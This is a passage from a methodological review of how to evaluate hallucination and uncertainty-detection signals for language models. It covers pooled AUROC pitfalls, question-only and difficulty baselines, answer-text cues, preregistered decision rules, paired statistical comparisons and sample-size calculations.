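Pooling classes can inflate an AUROC even when the classes differ less sharply than in the earlier example with nonsense questions. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 ordinary items wrong and 80 of 100 unusual items wrong, and a signal gives every ordinary item a score of 0.2 and every unusual item a score of 0.8. Scores within each class are tied, so the AUROC for each class is 0.5. Pooling the classes gives 90 wrong answers and 110 right ones, which make 9,900 pairs. In 7,200 of them (80 × 90), a wrong unusual answer scores higher than a right ordinary one, and the 2,500 pairs within a class all tie. The pooled AUROC is (7,200 + ½ × 2,500) ÷ 9,900, or about 0.85, although the signal only identifies the class.

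Pooling also obscures how well a signal ranks answers within each class. A better signal might separate the classes just as well and rank answers within each class with an AUROC of 0.70. Its pooled AUROC would be (7,200 + 0.70 × 2,500) ÷ 9,900, or 0.90. An improvement of 0.20 within each class therefore adds only 0.05 to the pooled AUROC.

This happened with ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model draws on supplied documents with how much it draws on what it learned in training. For Llama 2 (7B), its AUROC on the whole of RAGTruth was 0.73. Dubanowska and colleagues split the result by task and found 0.40 for writing from structured data, 0.64 for question answering and 0.58 for summaries. The overall score was higher than the score on any single task, and barely above the 0.71 for the task-only rule described earlier. They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations,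 and it identified the structured-data task perfectly. Any probe trained on the pooled data could therefore learn to recognise the task instead of the errors.

Single questions can act like classes too. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, sampled many responses to each question from five reasoning models and computed four scores from the token probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the scores were better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at picking out right responses to a single question. For GPT-OSS (20B), they were close to chance at picking out right responses, which is what a system needs when it chooses among several answers to one question. A system that withholds doubtful answers has to compare different questions, so information about their difficulty is useful, but it may be able to get that from the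 question text without the signal.

### Guessing errors from the question alone

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well the question text alone predicts whether Llama 3 (8B) will answer correctly. They used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained a small network to make the prediction from those numbers. The network's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. The question text can help predict correctness because some subjects were harder for Llama than others, and questions with only two possible answers were easier to get right by chance.

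On the factual questions in ParaRel, the question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead roughly doubled even though both scores dropped. A probe's high score on subjects it was trained on is therefore a poor measure of how much the activations add to the question text.

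Seo and colleagues treat the classifier's score as information about the question and the rest as the model's awareness of itself. But the score can also contain information about Llama, because the classifier learns from Llama's errors and can learn which subjects Llama in particular is bad at. The classifier is still the right baseline for a probe, since both use the same labels.

How much the question text reveals varies between datasets. In *HARISSA* (2026), a question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on the medical exam MedQA. Word counts, as described earlier, worked well on SelfAware and poorly on CREPE. In *FactCheckmate* (2024), question-only classifiers were close to 50% accurate, while the paper's probes exceeded 70%.

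How much a signal adds to the question text also varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the strongest of four classifiers without access to activations. One used the words of the question, one used numerical features of the text, one added the subject, and one also added the test designer's difficulty category. On Kazei's test of 784 questions, a probe on Qwen3 (1.7B) predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. Among the obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate. On PopQA, the probe's average lead was 4.4 points for the same model but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 (3B). Kazei warns against reading much into leads of a point or two, because the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers while the baseline is the best of only four classifiers.

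### Difficulty as a baseline

In the Cisco study *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested signals for deciding when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten of the small model's answers to each question. The table shows how well this and other scores detected the small model's errors. The two arithmetic runs used the same 96 machine-generated problems, with new answers sampled for each run, and the GSM8K test used 250 school mathematics problems.

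| Score | Arithmetic, first run | Arithmetic, second run | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.647 |
| Difficulty, raw | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.649 |
| Difficulty, calibrated | – | – | 0.558 |

On the arithmetic problems, difficulty did as well as semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers. Difficulty was the number of digits times the number of operations, which a one-line program can calculate from the question. The two scores differed by at most 0.037, and resampling the answers changed semantic entropy's score by the same amount. On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat raw difficulty by 0.22, although semantic entropy itself seems to work about equally well on both kinds of problem.

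The raw baseline uses difficulty itself as the score. This assumes that harder questions are always more likely to belong to the group being detected, which is reasonable for errors but not, for example, for questions that the larger model would fix. The small model already gets the easiest questions right and both models fail on the hardest, so most of the questions that the larger model would fix are of medium difficulty. Raw difficulty scored only 0.522 on this target.

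The calibrated baseline does not make this assumption. To predict errors, it scores each question by the share of other questions of the same difficulty that the model got wrong. If fewer than eight others have the same difficulty, it uses the eight closest in difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend computing both baselines and requiring a signal to beat the higher one.

The way the calibrated baseline is calculated has a flaw, though. Suppose ten questions are equally difficult and the model gets five wrong. The baseline scores each answer by the share of the other nine that are wrong, which is 0.44 (four of nine) for a wrong answer and 0.56 (five of nine) for a right one. It therefore rates every right answer as more likely to be wrong than any wrong answer, when it should give all ten the same score. This flaw may partly explain why the baseline did worse than raw difficulty on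 GSM8K, and it exaggerates semantic entropy's lead over the baseline. Evaluators can avoid the problem by estimating the error rates on a separate set of questions.

When a signal only ties with a difficulty measure, its usefulness depends on whether developers can compute that measure for new questions. On the arithmetic problems they can, so a developer could use the one-line program instead of the signal. On GSM8K, difficulty was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which nobody has for a new question, so a signal that only ties with this measure may still be worth using. Beating the measure is more impressive, but the number of lines is a crude measure, and a signal could beat it by tracking other kinds of difficulty.

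### Checking the room for improvement and forecasting a failure

A test can also leave little room for a signal to improve accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, passing every question to the larger model gave an accuracy of 65.6%, and a perfect choice between the two models would have given 67.7%. The difference comes from just two questions, which only the small model got right. On GSM8K, the figures were 48.4% and 57.2%, so a good signal could help more. When there is no second model, the equivalent check is to count the errors and compute the baselines first. If answer length already has an AUROC of 0.95 in some class, it would be hard to show that another signal is better there.

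A signal's cost can also outweigh its benefit. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate that drawing ten samples for every GSM8K question and sending 56% of the questions to the larger model would cost 39% more than sending it all of them. Five samples detected errors about as well as ten.

They also tried a signal based on similar past questions, which takes less compute. A program stores questions and whether each model answered them correctly. For a new question, it finds the stored questions with the most similar text and takes a weighted vote of their results. On the arithmetic problems, this predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.908.

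Before repeating the test on GSM8K, the researchers checked whether the difficulty of a question's neighbours predicted its own difficulty. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.98, so questions with similar text had similar difficulty, and the vote was just another way of reading difficulty from the question. They predicted that the method would fail on GSM8K, where the question doesn't show the number of solution steps. The AUROC there was 0.518, and the correlation with difficulty was 0.23.

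Correctly forecasting a result is better evidence for an explanation than explaining the result afterwards. The evidence here still comes from two datasets, with 60 and 100 test questions and no confidence intervals, though the drop is far too large to be sampling noise. The lookup can also predict the small model's errors from the question alone. On GSM8K it did so with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for semantic entropy. This is probably the study's best evidence that semantic entropy adds information beyond the question text on that dataset.

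### When the answer text gives the label away

The wording of answers can reveal as much as the wording of questions. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 (70B). It also tested four of the methods on two datasets with 11 other models, which ranged from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of the datasets place a correct and a false answer in the prompt. Their control, TxtEmb, uses no language model and measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The table shows AUROCs for the control and some of the methods. DRIFT, their own probe, uses differences between layers.

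| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb (control) | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The paper counts an AUROC above 0.85 as validated only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.80 and it beats the control by more than 0.05. Three results passed, all on HaluBench, including one from DRIFT. SAPLMA beat the control there by about as much as DRIFT did, and both probes averaged 0.879 across the 12 models, but the list of checks doesn't include SAPLMA.

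The paper summarizes every method as scoring between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. It also gives DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, as 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. Until these conflicts are resolved, the low scores on RAGTruth are weak evidence that detection there is impossible. The paper also describes RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) notes that the dataset consists of fixed responses written by several other models. Llama 3.3 was therefore probably reading other models' errors rather than making its own.

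### A tie doesn't prove a shared cue

Two methods can have the same AUROC and be right about different answers. A score within 0.05 of the control's therefore doesn't show that a method is detecting the same differences in wording, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer it does. Suppose a control and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.80. Combining them still gives 0.80 if the probe only repeats the control's ranking, but the best combination gives 0.88 if their errors are independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

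The paper's own results show that a method can fail to use an available cue. On HaluEval, the control scored 0.98 and SAPLMA scored 0.54. However, the control compares answers with the reference, which a probe could do only if the reference was in the prompt.

The better evidence comes from removing the cue. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, replacing a set in which ChatGPT had written the false answers. Wording probably explains part of the drop, but the errors themselves also changed.

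Researchers had the same argument earlier about models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Classifiers that read only the second sentence did better than chance, which suggested that models that read both might be ignoring the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this by editing the first sentence, and the models that read both got many items right that no one-sentence classifier could. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that some of these models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

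A weak control can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier that read only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the simpler control had missed a shortcut in the data. Similarly, DRIFT's lead over TxtEmb on HaluBench doesn't rule out shortcuts that TxtEmb misses. HaluBench mixes several subject areas, and PARALLAX has no baseline that uses only the subject.

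Two tests are more informative than comparing AUROCs. The first is to fit one model on the control alone and another on the control plus the signal, then compare them on new questions. If the second model does no better, the signal adds nothing useful to the control, whatever cue the signal uses. The fitting needs care. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a regression on 24,576 activation values and a handful of text features gave the text features almost no weight, so the researcher compressed the activations before combining the two. Adding the compressed activations improved the AUROC by only 0.014 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.050) over a baseline that used difficulty and the words in the first 48 tokens of the answer.

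The second test is to change the cue without changing which answers are correct, for example by rewriting right and wrong answers in the same style and at the same length. A signal that depends on the original wording should then perform worse.

### A minimum set of baselines

An evaluation should report at least six baselines in every input class.

| Baseline | How to compute it | What a tie with it suggests |
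|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Take −log of the probability of the displayed answer | Extra computation isn't worthwhile |
| Answer length | Count the tokens in the answer | The signal may only detect long or short answers |
| Question-only classifier | Train a small text classifier on the probe's questions and labels | The question may reveal as much as the activations |
| Difficulty | Use features such as digit counts, and say whether they are free or privileged | The signal may only track difficulty |
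| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels within each class and repeat the whole training procedure | The score may come from the class mix or overfitting |
| Random score | Draw a random number for each answer, many times | The result may be chance |

The sequence-probability baseline performs better on some datasets than on others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports baseline AUROCs from 0.61 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA to 0.76 on HotpotQA.

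Length alone often predicts errors well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence, question type and data group raised it only to 0.858. On narrow questions with short answers, however, length had an AUROC of 0.449. A signal can also predict errors without depending on length, even where length predicts them well. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found that the share of Llama 2 (13B) responses with unsupported claims rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest, but their signals showed no consistent relation to length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* controls for length by comparing only right and wrong answers of similar length, which brought the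 AUROC of length down to between 0.50 and 0.53.

Shuffling labels is a useful control only if it happens before the probe is trained. PARALLAX shuffles the test labels after training, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5 for any probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its score from the real probe's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refines this method for activations taken at different positions in a model's reasoning. It shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate. On average, the real probes' AUROC was about 0.28 higher than the controls' for a Llama model and about 0.26 higher for a Qwen model.

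Shuffling labels within input classes works the same way. In the pooling example, a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still reach a pooled AUROC of 0.85 by recognising unusual items. If the real probe reached 0.90, only the extra 0.05 would come from telling right answers from wrong ones within a class.

Random scores show how far chance alone can move a result. With W wrong and C correct answers, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of √[(W + C + 1) ÷ (12 × W × C)]. The ordinary class in the pooling example has 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones, which gives a standard deviation of 0.097, so about 95% of random scores would have an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.69. A signal with an AUROC of 0.65 in that class would therefore be hard to distinguish from guessing. A signal clearly above chance still has to beat the strongest of the other baselines by a margin that the evaluator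 sets before seeing the results.

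## How to write a decision rule before seeing the results

An evaluator who sets the margin after seeing the results can pick one that the signal happens to meet. They can also choose the marking method, the baselines and most other parts of the test to favor the signal. A decision rule states in writing which results will count as success, failure or no verdict. Preregistration means writing such a plan before the results exist, usually by depositing a dated copy that the researchers can't alter later.

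### How later choices inflate success

Suppose a new signal is exactly as good as its baseline, and the estimated difference in AUROC has a standard error of 0.028, about right for 300 items. A single analysis chosen in advance is equally likely to show a gain or a loss. But a researcher might try ten analyses with different layers, marking methods and treatments of abstentions, and report the best. If the ten results were independent, the best would show a gain of 0.043 on average. Analyses of the same answers share much of their noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, about 0.03 if the results have a correlation of 0.5.

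This can happen without any dishonesty. A researcher who gets a disappointing result has a reason to look for faults in the marking, while one who gets a good result doesn't.

A separate test set is only a partial defence, because the researcher can still redefine the problem. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from social media. With the same data and model, predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts is close to 100% accurate, because few posts do, but the model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and drop the second.

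### A plan in two phases

Nobody can describe a trained probe before training it, so Hofman and colleagues split the plan into two phases. Researchers complete phase A before any training, setting out the research question, outcome, data, measures and baselines. They complete phase B after training and validation but before testing, recording the final model, the random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to phase A.

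Before phase A, researchers may look at the data but not at how the features relate to the outcome. An evaluator of uncertainty signals can therefore check the wording of the questions and measure the model's accuracy on a pilot set, but can't yet compare any signal with the correctness labels. The table shows the protocol adapted to the test suite.

| Element | What the rule states | Phase |
|---|---|---|
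| Primary measure | AUROC within each class, with PRR as a secondary measure | A |
| Marking method | The marking model, its prompt and the human check | A |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals, empty outputs and unusable confidences | A |
| Baselines | Each baseline by name, with its formula and tuning budget | A |
| Direction | A higher score means a likelier error | A |
| Margins | The smallest worthwhile gain and the largest acceptable loss | A |
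| Interval | Its level and how to compute it | A |
| Verdicts | Which results mean pass, fail or no verdict | A |
| Seeds | The number of training runs and how to combine them, then the seeds used | A, then B |
| Final signal | The layer, weights and settings | B |
| Sealed test set | Who holds the labels and who has seen them | A, then B |

The rule should state whether a high score means an answer is more or less likely to be wrong, because reversing a useless signal after seeing the results can make it look better than chance. With 150 right and 150 wrong answers, choosing the better direction afterwards raises the average AUROC of random scores from 0.5 to about 0.53. The rule should also specify any exclusions, because they can mean that signals are tested on different questions. If the model states no usable confidence for 40 hard questions, dropping them for that signal alone makes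 its test easier. The rule could instead give those replies the highest uncertainty score.

Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. When the researchers asked what they would do about a low test score, three of the six described steps that involved using the test data again. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the protocol leads to more accurate results, but it suggests that filling in a form isn't enough to stop people from reusing test data.

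A dated record of a decision rule is weaker evidence when only the researcher keeps it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) fixed its rules in the project's own files and recorded a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It states that this isn't a deposit with an outside registry. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but a researcher could privately hash five different rules and reveal only the one that the signal passed. A public deposit makes this harder to hide.

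The plan should also say what happens if someone departs from it. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". This strict rule removes the temptation to argue afterwards that a particular change didn't matter. When the rule itself has flaws, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) leaves the original file unedited, so readers can see what the researchers first promised.

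### Comparing two signals on the same answers

Each signal's AUROC depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If both signals score the same answers, much of this luck affects them equally and cancels out in the difference:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs. The correlation r measures how closely the two AUROCs would rise and fall together if the test were repeated with new questions. When SE₁ and SE₂ are equal, the standard error of the difference is the same as that of either AUROC if r is 0.5, and 41% larger if r is 0.

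Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models' scores, and it matters just as much for AUROCs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculated the sample size needed for an 80% chance of telling an AUROC of 0.825 from one of 0.90. If the two methods are tested on separate cases, the study needs 176 cases of each kind for each method, or 704 in all. If both methods score the same cases and r is 0.5, 176 cases in total are enough.

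The evaluator can estimate r from the test itself. *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* describes how to do this without assuming any particular distribution of scores.

Items that share a source aren't independent. MGSM, for example, contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error of a model's MGSM score was 1.88 times as large after accounting for this. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large.

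An evaluator can allow for shared sources by resampling whole question families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, keeping all the versions of a question together. For two uncertainty signals, the procedure is:

1. Draw question families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test.
2. Include every version of each family drawn, with both signals' scores.
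3. Compute the difference in AUROC within each class.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the differences form a 90% interval.

The number of families matters more than the number of items. In the long-input design described earlier, each question has 18 padded versions, so 300 padded items would come from only about 17 questions. Resampling the test items also doesn't capture the random variation between probe training runs, so the rule has to include the number of runs to use.

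### Showing a gain and ruling out a loss

A superiority test checks whether a signal is better than its baseline, or better by more than a stated margin. A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss relative to the baseline is smaller than a stated margin. A signal designed for unusual inputs needs both tests, because a gain on nonsense questions may not justify a large loss on ordinary ones.

A signal passes a non-inferiority test only if every loss in the confidence interval is small enough to accept, so a small test will usually be inconclusive. Researchers sometimes treat "no significant difference" as evidence that nothing was lost, but a small test will often miss a harmful loss. With a standard error of 0.028, for example, a true loss of 0.05 would fail to reach significance 57% of the time.

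### Success in every class or in any class

A signal that is no better than its baseline has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. If a researcher tests it on seven unusual classes and claims success if it passes on any of them, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, assuming the results are independent.

Requiring success in every class doesn't have this problem. Suppose the signal is better in six classes but not in the seventh. It can pass falsely only if it passes the seventh by chance, which has a 5% probability, so the rule needs no correction for the number of classes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) draws the same distinction for drugs tested on several outcomes.

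In a decision rule, "beat the best baseline" should mean beating every named baseline, with a separate interval for each comparison. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a rule of this kind, which required a probe to beat four baselines at once.

Requiring success everywhere makes good signals fail more often. As the FDA notes, a study with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes has only a 64% chance of success on both. The FDA rejects loosening the tests to compensate and recommends a larger sample.

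A researcher who wants to claim success in any class can use Holm's method, which sets stricter thresholds. The researcher first computes a p-value for each class, which is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the signal had no real gain. The researcher then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of classes. After each success, the researcher lowers the divisor by one and tests the next p-value, stopping at the first failure. The table uses invented p-values for four classes.

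| Class | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Success |
| Style shift | 0.015 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | Success |
| Nonsense | 0.030 | 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 | No success, so stop |
| Topic shift | 0.040 | – | Not tested |

The simpler Bonferroni method uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every class and would have accepted only the first. Holm's method gives the same protection against false successes and accepts at least as many true ones.

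Researchers disagree about when a correction is needed. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that it is needed for a claim that rests on at least one success among several tests, but not for a separate claim about each hypothesis. For example, testing other classes doesn't change the 5% chance of a false success in the nonsense class. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, takes the stricter view that a correction should cover every comparison made. That study compared nine models' published scores on the MMLU exam, 36 pairs in all, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't significant after Holm's correction. An ordinary test gives each of those three gaps an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, so Rubin's approach would accept all three as separate claims.

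Rubin's argument holds for a class of inputs that someone cares about before seeing the results. A company that expects many misleading prompts can name that class as its main test and skip the correction for multiple comparisons. But a paper that tests seven classes and reports the two best in its abstract needs the correction, because it is in effect claiming that there is an effect in at least one class.

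### A worked rule

The rule below is for a signal that should improve on its baselines in all seven unusual classes without losing much on ordinary questions. Each end of a 90% interval leaves out 5%, so comparing one end with a threshold is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

1. An unusual class passes if the interval for the gain lies wholly above 0.03 for every named baseline. It fails if the interval lies wholly below 0.03 for any of them.
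2. The ordinary class passes if the interval lies wholly above −0.02 for every baseline, and fails if it lies wholly below −0.02 for any of them.
3. A class gives no verdict in all other cases, or if it has fewer than 100 right or 100 wrong answers.
4. The signal passes if all eight classes pass and fails if any class fails. Otherwise there is no verdict.

The table applies the rule to invented results against a single baseline.

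| Class | Items | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss fact | 300 | +0.09 | 0.044 to 0.136 | Pass |
| Topic shift | 300 | +0.05 | 0.004 to 0.096 | No verdict |
| Style shift | 300 | −0.03 | −0.076 to 0.016 | Fail |
| Ordinary | 3,650 | −0.005 | −0.018 to 0.008 | Pass |

On the topic shift, the signal is probably better than the baseline, but the test is too small to show that it is better by 0.03, so it would be a mistake to call the signal a failure. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a robotics model, reported a similar verdict, "cannot be settled at this budget", for one of its registered rules.

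The fourth part of the rule should also require the evaluator to apply Holm's method across the classes before declaring a failure, because a single failed class is enough to fail the signal.

#### How many items the rule needs

The interval widths come from the formula that Hanley and McNeil use for the standard error of an AUROC, A, with W wrong and C correct answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (W − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (W × C)

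Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both score higher than a random correct one. Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer scores higher than two random correct ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

Suppose A is 0.75 for both signals and half of the 300 answers are wrong. Then Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so

SE² = [0.1875 + 149 × 0.0375 + 149 × 0.0804] ÷ 22,500 = 0.00079

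The standard error is 0.028 for each AUROC, and also for their difference if the correlation between them is 0.5. The exponential assumption makes little difference, since the standard error for each AUROC would be 0.0278 instead of 0.0281 if the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of showing some gain, the true gain must be at least 2.80 standard errors, or 0.079. That is 1.96 standard errors to reach significance plus 0.84 to allow for moderately bad luck. A one-sided test needs 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors, or 0.070. The rule requires the test to show a gain above 0.03, so the true gain has to be about 0.10. A test of this size would be inconclusive for many useful signals.

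The ordinary class needs far more items. An 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.02 when the signals are really equal requires a standard error of at most 0.02 ÷ 2.49, or 0.0080. The formula then gives about 1,820 wrong and 1,820 correct answers, or roughly 3,650 items. With 300 items, an equally good signal would pass only 18% of the time. Accepting a loss of up to 0.05 would cut the requirement to about 580 items.

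These figures depend heavily on the error rate. If only 30 of the 300 answers are wrong, the standard error rises to 0.053, and the smallest gain that a two-sided test can reliably detect is about 0.15. A pilot run to measure the model's accuracy in each class is therefore worth doing before choosing the number of items. A stronger correlation between the signals, with r at 0.8, lowers the detectable gain from 0.079 to 0.050 when half the answers are wrong.

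An 80% chance of passing in each class is also too low, because the signal has to pass in all of them. If the eight results were independent, a signal that met the assumptions in every class would pass the whole rule only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Raising that to 80% requires about a 97% chance in each class, which takes roughly 610 items in each unusual class, if the true gain is 0.10, and 7,500 ordinary items. Classes built from the same questions will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers these numbers somewhat, but having to beat several baselines raises them.

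### Choosing the margins

A margin should be the smallest difference that would change someone's decision about the signal. Suppose a signal based on extra samples costs 1 cent per question, a missed error costs $2, and 10% of answers are wrong. If the signal catches an extra share g of the errors, it saves 0.1 × g × $2 per question. This exceeds the signal's cost when g is more than 5 percentage points.

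To convert a gain in errors caught into an AUROC margin, we need to assume how the system uses the scores. Suppose it flags the most uncertain answers, with a threshold that flags 20% of the correct ones, and the scores for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. A signal with an AUROC of 0.75 then catches 54.5% of errors, and one with 0.78 catches 59.9%. A gain of 5 percentage points therefore corresponds to an AUROC margin of about 0.03.

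If a missed error cost $20, the break-even gain would be about 0.003, and detecting a gain that small would take about 160,000 test items. The cost of computation would hardly matter, so the evaluator could just test whether the signal is better at all.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models can report about themselves, set an equivalence margin of 0.05, a fifth of a score on the development data. This prevents anyone from moving the margin after the test, but it bases the margin on the size of an earlier result rather than on how much a difference matters to a user.

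The two margins in the worked rule also have to be chosen together. Under the same assumptions, a fall in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.73 on ordinary questions lowers the share of errors caught by 3.5 percentage points. A new signal that only just met both margins would catch fewer errors overall unless at least 39% of all errors came from unusual inputs. If a system mostly receives ordinary questions, the acceptable loss in AUROC should be much smaller than 0.02, or the system should use the new signal only on inputs it classifies as unusual.

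### Leaving room for exploration

The main objection to fixed rules is that much useful research starts from something nobody planned to look for. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) makes this case against requiring preregistration. Machine learning often advances by building benchmarks and studying errors, and a requirement would favour questions that are easy to specify in advance. Hullman also points out that using data twice doesn't invalidate a result if the analysis accounts for how the researcher made the choices. Corrections for multiple tests and methods that allow limited reuse of a test set both do this.

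Hullman objects to treating preregistration as a mark of quality but also helped write the two-phase protocol. These positions are compatible because the protocol allows exploration. Researchers can register secondary analyses in phase B, report changes to the plan, and label anything else exploratory. One student in the trial worried that the protocol would have ruled out an earlier project, then realised that the project had been exploratory and didn't need the protocol. In *PREP-Eval*, their general protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues likewise describe the plan as "not carved in stone" and expect one round of testing to change the goals of the next.

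Labelling findings as exploratory resolves most of the objection for uncertainty signals, because new test questions are fairly easy to make. A researcher who notices that a probe works well on questions about dates can report this as exploratory, then write 600 new date questions and test the idea under a fixed rule. This works less well when test questions are scarce, for example because a doctor has to mark the answers. Setting some aside then leaves fewer for exploration, and it may be better to use one of the corrections that Hullman lists.

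A rule written before the results can still be too easy to pass. For example, a researcher can register a weak baseline, a margin of zero or a marking method that favours the signal. Readers therefore need to judge the rule itself as well as whether the researcher followed it.

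## What happened in studies that fixed their rules in advance

Five studies from 2026 fixed their rules before they had results, and their verdicts were often unfavourable. Three concern uncertainty signals. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared signals before and after a simulated user tried to talk a model out of its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated an earlier test of a signal based on step-by-step reasoning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models withhold answers that are too likely to be wrong, and whether decisions based on P(True) would be better. The other two, *Before the Choice* and *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), looked for intermediate results in a model's activations, but their rules ran into problems that could also arise in tests of uncertainty signals.

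### Who could have changed the plan?

Only Cochran used a public registry. The Open Science Framework (OSF) has held a dated copy of the plan since 29 August 2026, and the main runs began the next day. The start date comes from Cochran's own logs, because a registry can't show whether anyone ran the experiment earlier.

Moon hashed the plan before the main run and logged each later change. One record has an outside timestamp, which Moon obtained after running every model but before grading any answers. The timestamp protects the hypotheses that depend on graded answers, but it gives less protection to two others because the outputs that decide them already existed. Moon kept the hash of the original plan but not an exact copy of the file, so nobody can check the hash against the plan.

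| Study | Kind of record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran | Public registry | The plan and its date |
| Moon | Own hashes, one outside timestamp | That a plan existed before grading |
| *Before the Choice* | Own hashes and access logs | That the files match the published hashes |
| Tran | Plans in the supplement, dated commits on request | The plans, but not independently their dates |
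| Merin | Plans frozen in commits | A list giving the status of every analysis |

A commit is a saved version of a project's files, and the person who saves it can set its date. Records like this, which researchers keep themselves, are more convincing when the results go against their hypothesis, since few people would backdate a rule to make their own hypothesis fail.

### A probe after misleading persuasion

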